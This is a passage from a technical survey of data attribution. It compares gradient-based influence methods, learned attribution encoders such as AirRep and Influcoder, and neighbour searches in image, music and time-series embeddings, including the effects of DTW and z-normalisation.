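where *a* is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order. If they agree on 65% of pairs, τ is 0.3, and if τ is 0, they agree on only half, as they would by guessing. The two measures can come apart in the study because the prediction test fits a separate weight for each test text, and this weight can be negative. If one method ranks the documents in exactly the reverse order of another, τ is −1, but each predicts the other perfectly. Averaged over many texts, the correlation could then be near zero while the predictions still beat chance. That kind of agreement is no use to someone who wants to replace a slow method with a fast one.

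A simpler explanation is that different documents can contain the same information. If 50 documents state a fact, two methods can each find 25 of them, with none in common, and get the same recall. Pezeshkpour and colleagues' deletion results for BERT also support this explanation.

### How far can the gradient-based methods be trusted?

As the comparisons so far indicate, gradients are on balance the more reliable guide to influence. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. Three experiments from 2026 help show what gradients respond to.

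Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the subject of a question from the format of its answer. They took questions from five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and code, and wrote each set in seven answer formats, such as True/False, a letter from A to D, or JSON (a structured data format). For each of the 35 resulting datasets, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer for 64 examples. They compared the datasets by the average cosine similarity of their gradients.

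Gradients within one dataset also vary, which pulls the averages between datasets towards zero. Kim and colleagues corrected for this with

$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

where ĉ(A, B) is the average cosine between the two datasets, and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the averages within each. If the average is 0.04 between two datasets and 0.1 within each of them, for instance, the corrected value is 0.4.

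The corrected cosine was close to that value for different benchmarks with the same kind of answer, but near 0 for the same benchmark with different kinds of answer. A maths question and a trivia question therefore have similar gradients if both answers are letters, but changing the maths question's answer from a letter to True or False gives a nearly unrelated gradient. The pattern appeared early in pretraining and persisted through later training. It also appears in published data selections by LESS, which selected examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the available data for a multiple-choice target benchmark.

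This is strong evidence against treating a high gradient cosine as a sign that two examples involve the same knowledge or skill. It is weaker evidence against using gradients to measure influence, because examples with letter answers do teach a model to answer with letters. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data in the right format often improves benchmark scores. Their averages also compare whole datasets, so they do not show how well gradients rank documents when all the answers have the same format, as in most fact-tracing tests.

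Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested gradient methods against training data whose effect they had verified. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They then removed every sentence they could find with a particular property, such as a reflexive pronoun or both halves of a fact like "Paris" and "France", and retrained the models without those sentences. They kept only the test items that the original model got right and the retrained model got wrong, because the removed sentences, as a group, accounted for the correct answers on those items.

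Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether gradient methods would rank the removed sentences highly. To isolate the property, they subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong version of the test item from its influence on the correct version, for example "The boy hurt herself" from "The boy hurt himself". With the largest models, up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the right property for constructions like "There are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives. BM25 scored 100% on reflexives simply by matching the pronoun. For facts, the best results were 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia.

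The sentences that ranked highly without having the property were often still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". K-FAC is an influence function with a simplified Hessian. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of its top ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern at a much larger scale.

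The scores for facts are low partly because of what counted as correct. For less common entities, Sindlinger and colleagues had also removed sentences that mentioned only one half of the fact, but they did not count these as correct. Filtering out the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only three to four percentage points, so the model could often answer from indirect evidence, and a method may be right to rank such evidence highly. The experiment used one training run per setting and did not include hidden-state similarity.

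In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value. They then asked the model about each fact in a format that none of its supporting documents used. They changed one property at a time, whereas earlier benchmarks differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some and loses on others.

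Hidden-state similarity was weak in every setting. BM25 was strong throughout because each invented function had a unique name. TRAK found about 90% of the relevant documents when each fact appeared in one document, but under 10% when it appeared in 50. Adding documents that copied the question's format but described an irrelevant function reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero.

The weak result for hidden states seems to conflict with *DATE-LM*, where hidden states did well on larger models. A likely reason is that the fact appears in different places in the two studies' training texts. Both studies compare the hidden states of the last token. In *DATE-LM*, every training example is a short prompt followed immediately by the answer, so the last token's vector reflects the fact. Yu and colleagues wrote their documents in varied styles, so the last token may have little to do with the fact they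 want to trace.

Gradient methods use every token, but Yu and colleagues found that averaging drowns out the few that matter. The usual training loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token probability *p*, the loss is −log *p*, and its gradient is

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Once the model has learned a fact well, it may give the key token a probability *p* of 0.99. The factor 1 − *p* then multiplies that token's gradient by 0.01, so the best evidence for the fact almost disappears from the document's score. Yu and colleagues dropped this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per fact and misleading look-alikes, the two changes together raised the gradient dot product's recall from 0.01 to 1.00. Either change alone raised it only to about a third.

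Dropping the factor also improved the retraining results of three gradient methods by up to 4.9 times on the real facts of Akyürek and colleagues. So gradient methods had done poorly at fact tracing partly because of how researchers combined the tokens' scores. A neighbour search that reduces a whole document to one vector may lose the key tokens in a similar way. Comparing hidden states token by token could help, but it would require storing far more vectors.

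## Can an embedding be trained so that its neighbours are the influential examples?

Most embeddings used for attribution were not designed for it, and their similarities are often a poor guide to influence. One remedy is to measure influence with a slow method for a limited number of cases, then train an encoder whose similarities reproduce those measurements. Finding the influential examples for a new query then takes only one pass through the encoder and a neighbour search. Encoders trained this way predict the effects of retraining better than off-the-shelf embeddings for both fine-tuned language models and image generators. In some tests on language models, they also beat gradient-based methods.

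### AirRep: learning from 10,000 fine-tuned models

AirRep, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, learns directly from retraining:

1. Set aside 10,000 texts as test examples and 100,000 others as training examples.
2. Draw 100 random subsets of 1,000 training examples each, and fine-tune a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each subset.
3. Record the loss of every fine-tuned model on every test example.
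4. Repeat the whole process 100 times with new draws, which makes 10,000 fine-tuned models.
5. Train an encoder to score the subsets, so that for each test example the subsets that led to a lower loss get higher scores.

The encoder starts out as GTE-Small, a general-purpose text embedding model with 30 million parameters. Let $e_x$ be its embedding of a test example *x*, and $e_i$ its embedding of training example *i*. The score of a subset *S* is

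$$f(x,S)=e_x\cdot\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i e_i \qquad\text{where}\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{|e_x\cdot e_i|}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{|e_x\cdot e_j|}}$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and the largest go to the examples with the largest absolute inner products. Suppose three training examples have inner products of 2, 0 and −1 with the test example. Their weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the subset scores 1.09. A second subset, whose three inner products are all 0.6, scores 0.6. A plain average would rank the second subset higher, at 0.6 against 0.33. Sun and colleagues chose this weighting because they observed that each test example depends on only a few training examples, while the others add noise.

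The weighting also lets the score capture some group effects that fixed scores miss. If each of the forty mushroom pictures has an inner product of 5 with the test picture, and the other 960 pictures in the subset have 0, the subset scores 4.30. Replacing five of the forty with irrelevant pictures lowers the score only to 4.22, but replacing all forty lowers it to 0. For a single training example, the weight is 1 and the score is the inner product, so an ordinary search can still produce a list of neighbours.

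To train the encoder, Sun and colleagues first convert each loss into a value *r* that is higher when the subset helped more, adjusted for how much the losses on that test example vary. They then minimise

$$-\sum_{r_i>r_j} w_{ij}\,\log\sigma(f_i-f_j) \qquad\text{where}\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

over pairs of subsets. Here $f_i$ is the encoder's score for subset *i*, and $w_{ij}$ is the gap between $r_i$ and $r_j$, capped at 5. Suppose one subset beats another by a gap of 2. The penalty is 0.25 if the encoder scores the better subset higher by 2, 1.39 if it scores them equally, and 4.25 if it scores the worse one higher by 2. Pairs with a gap below 0.1 get no weight, because random variation in training could easily have reversed their order.

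### How much the training helps

Sun and colleagues tested AirRep on four datasets not used to train it. FLAN, Alpaca and Tulu contain instructions with answers, and SafeRLHF contains safe and unsafe answers to questions. For each dataset, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 100 new random subsets and computed the LDS, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results of retraining. The table gives the LDS multiplied by 100.

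| Method | Numbers stored per example | Average | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer hidden states | 896 | 3.86 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1.89 | 11.94 |
| GTE-Small, untrained for attribution | 384 | 7.65 | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.14 | 26.80 |
| TF-IDF | – | 9.98 | 2.52 | 7.24 | 5.24 | 24.94 |
| LoGra (gradient-based) | 18,432 | 18.45 | 19.75 | 12.38 | 14.88 | 26.82 |
| AirRep | 384 | 26.23 | 21.11 | 22.58 | 15.14 | 46.08 |

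Outside SafeRLHF, hidden states and GTE-Small score below 2, so they barely predict which subsets help. The hidden states may have done badly partly because Sun and colleagues averaged the last layer's raw states over all tokens, which can let oversized dimensions dominate the search. AirRep is only slightly ahead of LoGra on FLAN and Tulu, and most of its lead comes from the other two datasets.

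The comparison favours AirRep in two ways. AirRep is trained to do almost exactly what the LDS measures, which is to rank random subsets by their effect on a test example. Sun and colleagues also computed each gradient-based baseline from a single saved copy of the model, although some of these methods normally combine several. An average LDS of 0.26 is still low, because a perfect method would score at least 0.85 here if training noise is as small as in the two text models that Vary and colleagues measured.

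Training the encoder matters more than weighting the examples. With a plain average instead of weights, training raised GTE-Small's score from 7.65 to 19.82, which was already above LoGra's. Weighting the examples added another 6.41. The same weighting made little difference to LoGra or the untrained GTE-Small.

On SafeRLHF, AirRep had a much higher LDS than the untrained GTE-Small but did slightly worse on the class test, finding examples with the right safety label 87.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for GTE-Small. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because AirRep's training conversations contained nothing harmful.

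In a practical test, each method was used to choose 1,000 training examples for each of FLAN's 66 tasks. Models trained on the examples chosen by AirRep did about as well as models trained on those chosen by gradient-based methods, or on all the data. None of these experiments involved deleting the nearest neighbours of a single test example and retraining, so they don't establish that a short list of AirRep neighbours accounts for a particular answer.

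### One encoder for many models

The AirRep encoder also works for models it was not trained on. Sun and colleagues trained it only on results from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but on FLAN it matched the best gradient-based methods for Qwen2.5 versions with up to seven billion parameters. It also beat LoGra on LLaMA-1B, a model from another family, although LoGra used that model's own gradients.

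This is convenient, but AirRep's neighbours, like the MoCo neighbours for images, can't explain why two models answer differently. AirRep also works on other models, which suggests that much of what it learned is about how training texts affect language models in general. Anyone who needs neighbours specific to one model would have to repeat the fine-tuning runs with that model.

### Paying before the first query

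The 10,000 fine-tuning runs took about 20 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, and training the encoder took another five hours, for a total of about 200 GPU-hours before the first query. Once trained, AirRep processes examples about 80 times as fast as LoGra.

Sun and colleagues calculated how many examples AirRep must process before its speed makes up for the time spent training a new encoder from scratch. They used an encoder trained on about 100,000 examples instead of ten million, which was just good enough to beat a version of LoGra with fairly small vectors. Including this training, AirRep took as long as LoGra to process about 475,000 examples, at 5.6 GPU-hours each. With 24 GPU-hours, AirRep could process more than 100 million examples and LoGra about two million. At the same speeds, AirRep would make up for the full 200 GPU-hours of training after roughly 17 million examples,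 which is a lot for a fine-tuning dataset but little for a pretraining corpus.

Imitating a gradient-based method instead of retraining takes much less computation. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) computed the cosine similarity between gradients for at least a few hundred pairs of texts, then trained a 68-million-parameter encoder to reproduce the ranking of those pairs. For Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, the encoder scored texts 35 times as fast as LoGra. Even when LoGra ran on a smaller stand-in model, the encoder took less total time, including setup, after 25,000 texts.

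On the false-fact task in *DATE-LM*, with Pythia-1B as the model, Influcoder's recall@50 was 0.460. The same encoder scored 0.279 without the training, the model's hidden states scored 0.376, and LESS, which compares gradients, scored 0.499. Influcoder took under eight minutes including setup, and LESS took 43. But Kachler and colleagues trained the encoder on other examples from the same dataset, and they report that it performs significantly worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. AirRep generalises better, possibly because its training set is much larger and more varied.

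An embedding trained to imitate gradients also inherits their errors. Schoenegger and Roth found that gradient-based methods agree only moderately with one another on full rankings, so the choice of method to imitate matters. AirRep avoids gradient errors by learning from actual retraining, although the retraining measurements are noisy.

*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) does the slow work in advance too, but without training an encoder. It simulates how each training example shifts the model's parameters and stores the result, so a query needs no gradients. In preliminary experiments, it matched or beat recent methods such as TRAK on the LDS.

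### Image generators

Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, obtained training examples for an attribution encoder without measuring influence. They fine-tuned separate copies of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, each on one photograph of an object or a few pictures in one artistic style. More than 18,000 copies generated over four million images. Since each copy was fine-tuned on known pictures, those pictures must have influenced the images it generated.

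They then added a linear layer to existing image encoders and trained it contrastively to place each generated image close to its source pictures and far from the sources of other images. They avoided using Stable Diffusion's original training images as the contrast, because the layer could have succeeded just by telling the datasets apart. The trained layer was better at finding the sources among a million other images, including for kinds of objects and artists absent from its training. When they instead fine-tuned a copy on 1,000 unrelated images, success in the original test was less predictive of success in finding the sources.

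A picture's presence in the fine-tuning data doesn't show how much it influenced the output, and the original training images influence the output too. A later retraining test suggests that the shortcut limits how well the embedding finds influential images. In their 2025 study of image generators, Wang and colleagues found that removing the 4,000 nearest training images had the same effect with or without the 2023 linear layer when they used the DINO encoder. With CLIP, adding the layer increased the rise in loss slightly, from 0.0064 to 0.0069.

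The 2025 study's own embedding did better because it learned from estimates of influence. The estimates come from unlearning, which turns the question around. The method changes the generator's parameters slightly to make it worse at producing the generated image $\hat z$, while limiting the damage to everything else. It then measures how much worse the generator has become on each training image *z*:

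$$\tau(\hat z,z)=L(z;\theta_{-\hat z})-L(z;\theta_0)$$

Here *L* is the loss, $\theta_0$ is the original parameters and $\theta_{-\hat z}$ is the parameters after unlearning. The training images whose loss rises most after unlearning probably had the most influence on the generated image. This method was the most accurate in the 2025 study's retraining test, but it is slow because it has to test every training image for each generated one.

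To train the embedding, Wang and colleagues ran the method on 5,000 generated images, but for each one they scored only the 10,000 nearest training images according to DINO. They then trained a small network on top of DINO and CLIP's text encoder to predict the ranking. One in ten of the images used to train the network came from outside the 10,000 and automatically got the worst rank. Including these images made the predictions slightly more accurate, but it meant that an influential image that looks nothing like the generated one could count as irrelevant.

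When Wang and colleagues removed 4,000 images chosen by the trained embedding, the loss rose by 0.0094, compared with 0.0080 when the same features were used before training. Relative to random removal, training raised the embedding's effect from 63% to 81% of the unlearning method's, and a query still took 19 milliseconds. Scoring the training pairs took as many evaluations as running the unlearning method in full on 500 generated images, so the embedding saves computation after roughly 500 queries, not counting the time to train it.

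They also trained an embedding for Stable Diffusion, but retraining such a large model would have taken too much compute, so the results show only that the embedding predicts the unlearning method's rankings better than untrained features do. The embedding also learns the order of the images but not how much each one matters, so it can't distinguish an output that depends heavily on one picture from one that depends a little on thousands.

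### Music, and the missing version for time series

In *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) applied the 2023 recipe to music. They fine-tuned 648 copies of three music generators on known clips, and trained linear layers on top of four audio encoders to find those clips among 228,000 others. For the best encoder, the average share of source clips in the top ten rose from 0.397 to 0.441. A second encoder improved by a similar amount, but the other two barely changed. A linear layer can only use information that the encoder already captures, and one of those two encoders was built to compress and reconstruct sound. As with the images, the task was harder with more sources. Doubling the clips per copy from three to six cut the average share found from 0.309 to 0.210.

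No published encoder appears to have been trained to reproduce measured influence for time series such as sensor readings or sales figures. But the slow influence measurements needed to train one do exist. *TimeInf* (2024) adapts influence functions to data in which each value depends on earlier ones, and *Lightweight Time Series Data Valuation on Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) proposes an approximation that takes less computation for large pretrained models. AirRep's ranking loss isn't specific to text, so its method could also work with a time-series encoder and a set of small models retrained on random subsets.

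The closest existing system is *TimeRAF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a forecaster that retrieves similar series from a database and learns which ones are useful as extra input. Its training process tests the retrieved series one at a time and teaches the retriever to give higher scores to those that lead to better forecasts. This reduced forecasting error on all six test datasets, by 0.3% to 3.8%, compared with a search by cosine similarity.

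A series can help as an input without having influenced the model during training, and the reverse is also possible. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the retrieved series improved forecasts. They would have had to remove those series from the training data and retrain the forecaster to find out whether the series had influenced its parameters.

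## How is a time series turned into a vector whose neighbours mean something?

A time series is already a list of numbers, so comparing two series of equal length doesn't require a neural network. This simple approach was hard to beat for years. But it finds the same neighbours whichever model made the prediction, so explaining a particular model still requires an encoder. Current encoders represent series well enough that a neighbour vote is nearly as accurate as a trained classifier. The greater risk is that routine data preparation, especially scaling, can erase the feature that matters.

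### Comparing the raw series

Euclidean distance compares the first value of one series with the first value of the other, the second with the second, and so on. It therefore treats a late event as a different event. Dynamic time warping (DTW) lets one series wait while the other moves on. Let $D(i,j)$ be the lowest cost of matching the first *i* points of series *a* with the first *j* points of series *b*. Then

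$$D(i,j)=(a_i-b_j)^2+\min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

starting from $D(1,1)=(a_1-b_1)^2$ and ignoring cells outside the table. The last cell gives the distance. Take *a* = (0, 2, 0, 0) and *b* = (0, 0, 2, 0), which have the same bump one step apart:

| | b₁ = 0 | b₂ = 0 | b₃ = 2 | b₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| a₂ = 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| a₃ = 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
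| a₄ = 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

The zeros mark the best match. The first point of *a* pairs with the first two points of *b*, the bumps pair with each other, and the last two points of *a* pair with the last point of *b*. The DTW distance is 0, whereas the squared Euclidean distance is 8. A flat series has a squared Euclidean distance of 4 from *a*, so a Euclidean search would rank a series with no bump above one with a late bump. Under DTW the flat series is still at distance 4, so *b* ranks first.

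Too much freedom would let DTW match unrelated events, so users usually limit how far apart in time two matched points can be. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, advise a limit of no more than 20% of the series' length for most problems. A limit of 0% gives Euclidean distance.

In *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off* (2016), Bagnall, Bostrom and colleagues tested 18 recent classification algorithms on 85 datasets, with 100 random splits of each. Only nine were significantly more accurate than both benchmarks (a single nearest neighbour under DTW and an ensemble of decision trees). In *Bake off redux* (2023), Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall found that two newer algorithms, MultiROCKET+Hydra and HIVE-COTEv2, were significantly better than the others they tested.

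### When raw neighbours should succeed

Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, describe conditions under which such a simple method should work. Their latent-source model assumes that all series come from *r* typical patterns, each with a fixed label. Nature picks a pattern, shifts it in time by up to $\Delta$ steps and adds noise of size σ. The classifier never sees the patterns themselves. It copies the label of the nearest training series, after trying every shift of up to $\Delta$ steps in either direction. The probability that this label is wrong is at most

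$$r\,e^{-n\pi_{\min}/8}+(2\Delta+1)\,n\,e^{-S^2/(16\sigma^2)}$$

where *n* is the number of training series, $\pi_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest pattern, and *S* is the smallest distance between any two training series with different labels, whatever the shifts.

The first term covers the risk that some pattern is missing from the training data. With ten equally common patterns, it is about 0.006 for 600 training series but above 1 for 100, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. The second term covers the risk that noise makes a series with the wrong label the nearest one. Chen and Shah suspect that bounds of this kind are loose, so the exact numbers matter less than the conditions that every pattern appears in the training data and that the classes differ by much more than the noise.

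Single heartbeats plausibly meet these conditions. An hour of machine vibration probably does not if one brief knock signals the fault, because noise from the rest of the hour adds to every distance and can outweigh the knock. The theory also covers only shifts in time, not the stretching that DTW allows, which Chen and Shah leave to future research.

They also analyse a weighted vote over all the training series, in which closer series count more. In their simulations, it beat the single nearest neighbour when only the start of a series was available, because a few correctly labelled series nearby could outvote a misleading nearest one.

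### What one vector covers

A convolutional network slides small filters along the series and produces a hidden state $h_t$ at each time step *t*. Many such classifiers then apply global average pooling, which is mean pooling over all *T* steps, and pass the result to a linear layer. The score for class *c* is

$$w_c\cdot e+b_c=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_c\cdot h_t+b_c \qquad\text{where}\qquad e=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t$$

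As with text classifiers, the natural embedding for a neighbour search is the final layer's input, here *e*. The sum also shows how much each moment contributed to the score, so users can mark the important moments in both the input and its neighbours. However, a brief event has little effect on *e*, because 10 steps out of 1,000 carry only 1% of the weight in the average.

The hidden state at one time step can depend on many other steps. Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2025), in *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts*, note that in a ten-block InceptionTime network, a common design, each output is computed from 343 input steps. For a shorter input, that can be the entire series. Their method builds a separate vector for each step from several layers, then clusters these vectors to find recurring patterns. A neighbour search over such vectors would return similar time steps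 rather than similar whole series.

TS2Vec, a contrastive encoder from 2022, also computes one vector per time step. During training, it cuts two overlapping stretches from the same series and learns to give each shared time step similar vectors in both, and to give different vectors to other time steps and other series. Max pooling across the time steps then produces one vector for the whole series, which keeps brief events but discards when and how often they happened.

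Pretrained models apply a single encoder to many datasets. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series Representations* (2026) describes three well-known ones, which were trained in different ways. MOMENT cuts a series into patches (short stretches of consecutive values) and learns to reconstruct patches hidden from it. Chronos learns to forecast. It rounds each scaled value to one of a fixed set of tokens, so it has a hidden state for every time step. Mantis uses contrastive learning and was built for classification.

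*MantisV2* (Feofanov, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a smaller successor to Mantis. The new model resizes each series to 512 steps by default and turns it into 32 tokens, plus a class token that gathers information from the others. The embedding joins the class token's hidden state to the average of the other 32 tokens' hidden states. Adding that average raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 single-channel datasets.

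### Frozen embeddings on the standard archives

In *Turning TS2Vec into a Foundation Model for Time Series Classification*, Feofanov, Tai and colleagues (2026) compared encoders on the UCR archive and on 27 multichannel datasets from the UEA archive. They kept each encoder frozen and trained a logistic regression on its embeddings. TS2Vec-FM is their pretrained version of TS2Vec.

| Encoder | Parameters used | UCR accuracy | UEA accuracy |
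|---|---|---|---|
| TS2Vec, trained separately on each dataset | 0.6 million | 81.4% | 70.8% |
| MOMENT | 161 million | 79.8% | 71.7% |
| Chronos-2 | 44 million | 82.4% | 72.4% |
| TS2Vec-FM | 1.6 million | 83.3% | 75.3% |
| MantisV2 | 2.2 million | 83.6% | 75.5% |

The two best encoders are also the smallest pretrained ones, and both were trained only on synthetic series. A network isn't always necessary, since a random forest on a set of simple statistics called Catch22+ reached 79.7% on UCR, about the same as MOMENT.

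These figures may overstate how good the neighbours are, because a trained classifier can ignore irrelevant dimensions and a neighbour search cannot. *Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification* (Fang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested neighbours directly on all 128 UCR datasets. A neighbour vote on embeddings from the original Mantis was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the best trained classifier on the same embeddings. For MOMENT the figures were 75.7% and 78.0%. Comparing each series with the average embedding of each class did much worse, at 70.5% for Mantis and 66.1% for MOMENT. One likely reason is that a class often contains several distinct patterns, as the latent-source model allows, and averaging blurs them.

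The choice of layer affects the results. Feofanov, Wen and colleagues got the best embeddings from the third of six layers in Mantis, and from an early layer in Chronos-2, whose later layers seem to specialise in forecasting. This may help explain why studies disagree about Chronos-2. In *Chronicle* (2026), a linear classifier on Chronos-2 embeddings scored only 37.6% on 24 datasets from the same two archives. In *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026), Chronos-2 outperformed both MOMENT and MantisV2 on ten multichannel datasets. Rankings of encoders therefore depend partly on how researchers extracted the vectors.

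The task is also easier in the archives than it often is in practice. Dau and colleagues acknowledge criticism that UCR series are neatly cut out, aligned and equal in length. Feofanov, Wen and colleagues found that models that treat each time step as an unrelated column in a table were competitive on many UCR datasets, so these datasets barely test whether an encoder can recognise a pattern that occurs later than usual.

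A pretrained encoder's neighbours cannot explain a classifier that does not use that encoder, as with MoCo's neighbours for images. Many time-series systems, however, train a small classifier that takes a frozen encoder's embedding as its input. If that classifier is a logistic regression, the link that Hanawa and colleagues found between embedding similarity and the gradient cosine covers every parameter learned from the training series except the constant terms.

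### Scaling can erase the evidence

The most common way to prepare a series is z-normalisation, which standardises its values using its own mean and standard deviation, not those of the whole training set. This removes the series' level and amplitude and leaves only its shape. Dau and colleagues defend the practice with GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements filmed on video. If the camera zooms in or an actor stands closer, the recorded heights change but the movement does not. Scaling can make a large difference to a neighbour search. Bagnall and colleagues report that on the Coffee dataset, labelling each series by its single nearest DTW neighbour is wrong 17.9% of the time with the original values and never after z-normalisation.

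But suppose a heart trace shows one beat as (0, 0, 1.5, 0, 0) millivolts and another as (0, 0, 0.3, 0, 0). Unusually low peaks can be a sign of fluid around the heart, so the difference could matter a great deal. After z-normalisation, both beats become

$$(-0.5,\ -0.5,\ 2,\ -0.5,\ -0.5)$$

and the distance between them is 0. No encoder can recover the difference afterwards. A search would return healthy beats as perfect matches for the weak one.

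Differences in level can be removed from a time series without also rescaling its amplitude. *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?* (2021) shows a heart trace whose average level varies dramatically from beat to beat for no medical reason. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would remove this drift and keep the height of the peaks.

This can also happen in real data. *NP-Free* (2023) shows three series from GunPointAgeSpan, a dataset related to GunPoint, that look alike after z-normalisation even though one is clearly different from the other two. The opposite error occurs with nearly flat series, where z-normalisation can amplify small fluctuations, according to *Evaluation of k-means time series clustering based on z-normalization and NP-Free* (2024). The faint noise of a switched-off sensor could then look as large as the vibration of a working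 machine.

Feofanov, Tai and colleagues trained two TS2Vec encoders on the same 100,000 synthetic series, one with raw values and one with z-normalised values. With a random forest classifier, z-normalising raised accuracy on UCR from 77.4% to 80.4% but lowered it on UEA from 72.0% to 70.6%. They suggest that an encoder trained contrastively relies on whatever distinguishes series most easily, which is amplitude when it is available and shape when it isn't. If so, an encoder trained on raw values may retrieve series of similar size but quite different shape. TS2Vec-FM, which takes both versions of the input, reached 81.1% on UCR and 73.9% on UEA with the same training data. MantisV2 z-normalises the series but adds the mean and standard deviation of each patch from the raw data.

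The scaling that gives the best accuracy may be wrong for an explanation. A deployed classifier that z-normalises its input cannot use amplitude, and neighbours chosen without regard to amplitude reflect this correctly. Plotting those neighbours in their original units would let a doctor notice that the classifier treats weak and strong heartbeats alike, a problem that plotting the scaled versions would hide.

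### Windows, timing and sampling rate

Long recordings need cutting into windows, and the length of the window limits what the neighbours can have in common. A year of hourly electricity readings has 8,760 values, which gives 8,737 one-day windows or 8,593 one-week windows if a new one starts every hour. The neighbours of a one-day window can share a morning peak. Only a longer window can show that the peak came after a quiet weekend. For explaining a model, the window should match the stretch of data that the model receives. (Neighbouring windows share almost all their values, so the search also has to exclude them.)

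Pooling over time makes an encoder less sensitive to when something happens. This is useful if the recording started at an arbitrary moment, but harmful if a peak in electricity use at 8 a.m. means something different from one at 8 p.m.

Mantis also learns to ignore small differences in speed. Its training cuts up to 20% off a series, stretches the rest back to the original length and trains the encoder to give both versions similar vectors. This suits gestures, which people make at different speeds. In a heart trace, though, the largest cut turns 100 beats per minute into 80, so the encoder learns to give those two heart rates similar vectors.

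Resizing every series to a fixed length can remove all information about speed. Ten seconds at 60 beats per minute and five seconds at 120 both contain ten beats, so after resizing to 512 steps they can look the same. Feofanov, Tai and colleagues found that resizing lowered TS2Vec-FM's average accuracy by only 0.2 points on the UCR archive and 0.6 on the UEA archive, where the original lengths run from 25 to 17,984 steps. The loss could be much greater for a task that depends on speed.

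Keeping the original length doesn't solve the problem if the sampling rates differ. A filter that spans 41 steps covers 0.82 seconds of a signal sampled 50 times a second, but 0.41 seconds of one sampled 100 times a second. Middlehurst and colleagues note that classification research usually assumes a single sampling rate within each dataset. Anyone combining recordings from different devices should first convert them to a common rate.

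### Several channels

For a recording with several channels, MantisV2 and TS2Vec-FM encode each channel separately and join the vectors end to end. Nine channels at 512 numbers each therefore give a vector of 4,608 numbers. If only one channel matters for the prediction, the other eight still affect the distance. In the *MantisV2* comparison, NuTime, another pretrained encoder, was among the weakest on UCR but third best on UEA. Feofanov, Wen and colleagues suspect that extra channels affect NuTime less because it uses only 128 numbers per channel.

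The units of the channels also matter when comparing raw series. If a weather station records temperature in degrees and pressure in pascals, a trivial pressure difference of 100 pascals outweighs a 10-degree difference in temperature. Dividing each channel by its typical range over the whole training set fixes this and preserves differences in amplitude between recordings. *Temporal Convolutional Neural Network for the Classification of Satellite Image Time Series* (2018) similarly rescales each type of measurement using its 2nd and 98th percentiles, so that a few extreme values don't set the scale.

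Z-normalising each channel within each recording would also remove differences in units, but it would erase the relative size of the channels. Feofanov, Tai and colleagues point out that in many multichannel datasets, the useful signal is that one channel deviates from the others.

Encoding the channels separately can also lose their relative timing. Suppose the pressure drops before the temperature rises in one kind of pump fault, and after it rises in another. If the encoder discards timing within each channel, the two faults get the same joined vector. An encoder that processes all the channels together can preserve the order of these changes. Chronos-2 accepts the channels jointly, and the original TS2Vec mixes them in its first layer.

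## Do the neighbours explain a time-series model's predictions?

Neighbours can help show which part of a time series separates one class from another, and in forecasting they can supply a prediction of their own. But there is much less evidence that they explain a particular model for time series than for images or text. No published study appears to report how often a time-series classifier agrees with a vote among the nearest neighbours in its own hidden states. The main retraining tests on time series do not cover neighbours from learned embeddings.

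### Heart traces and other classified series

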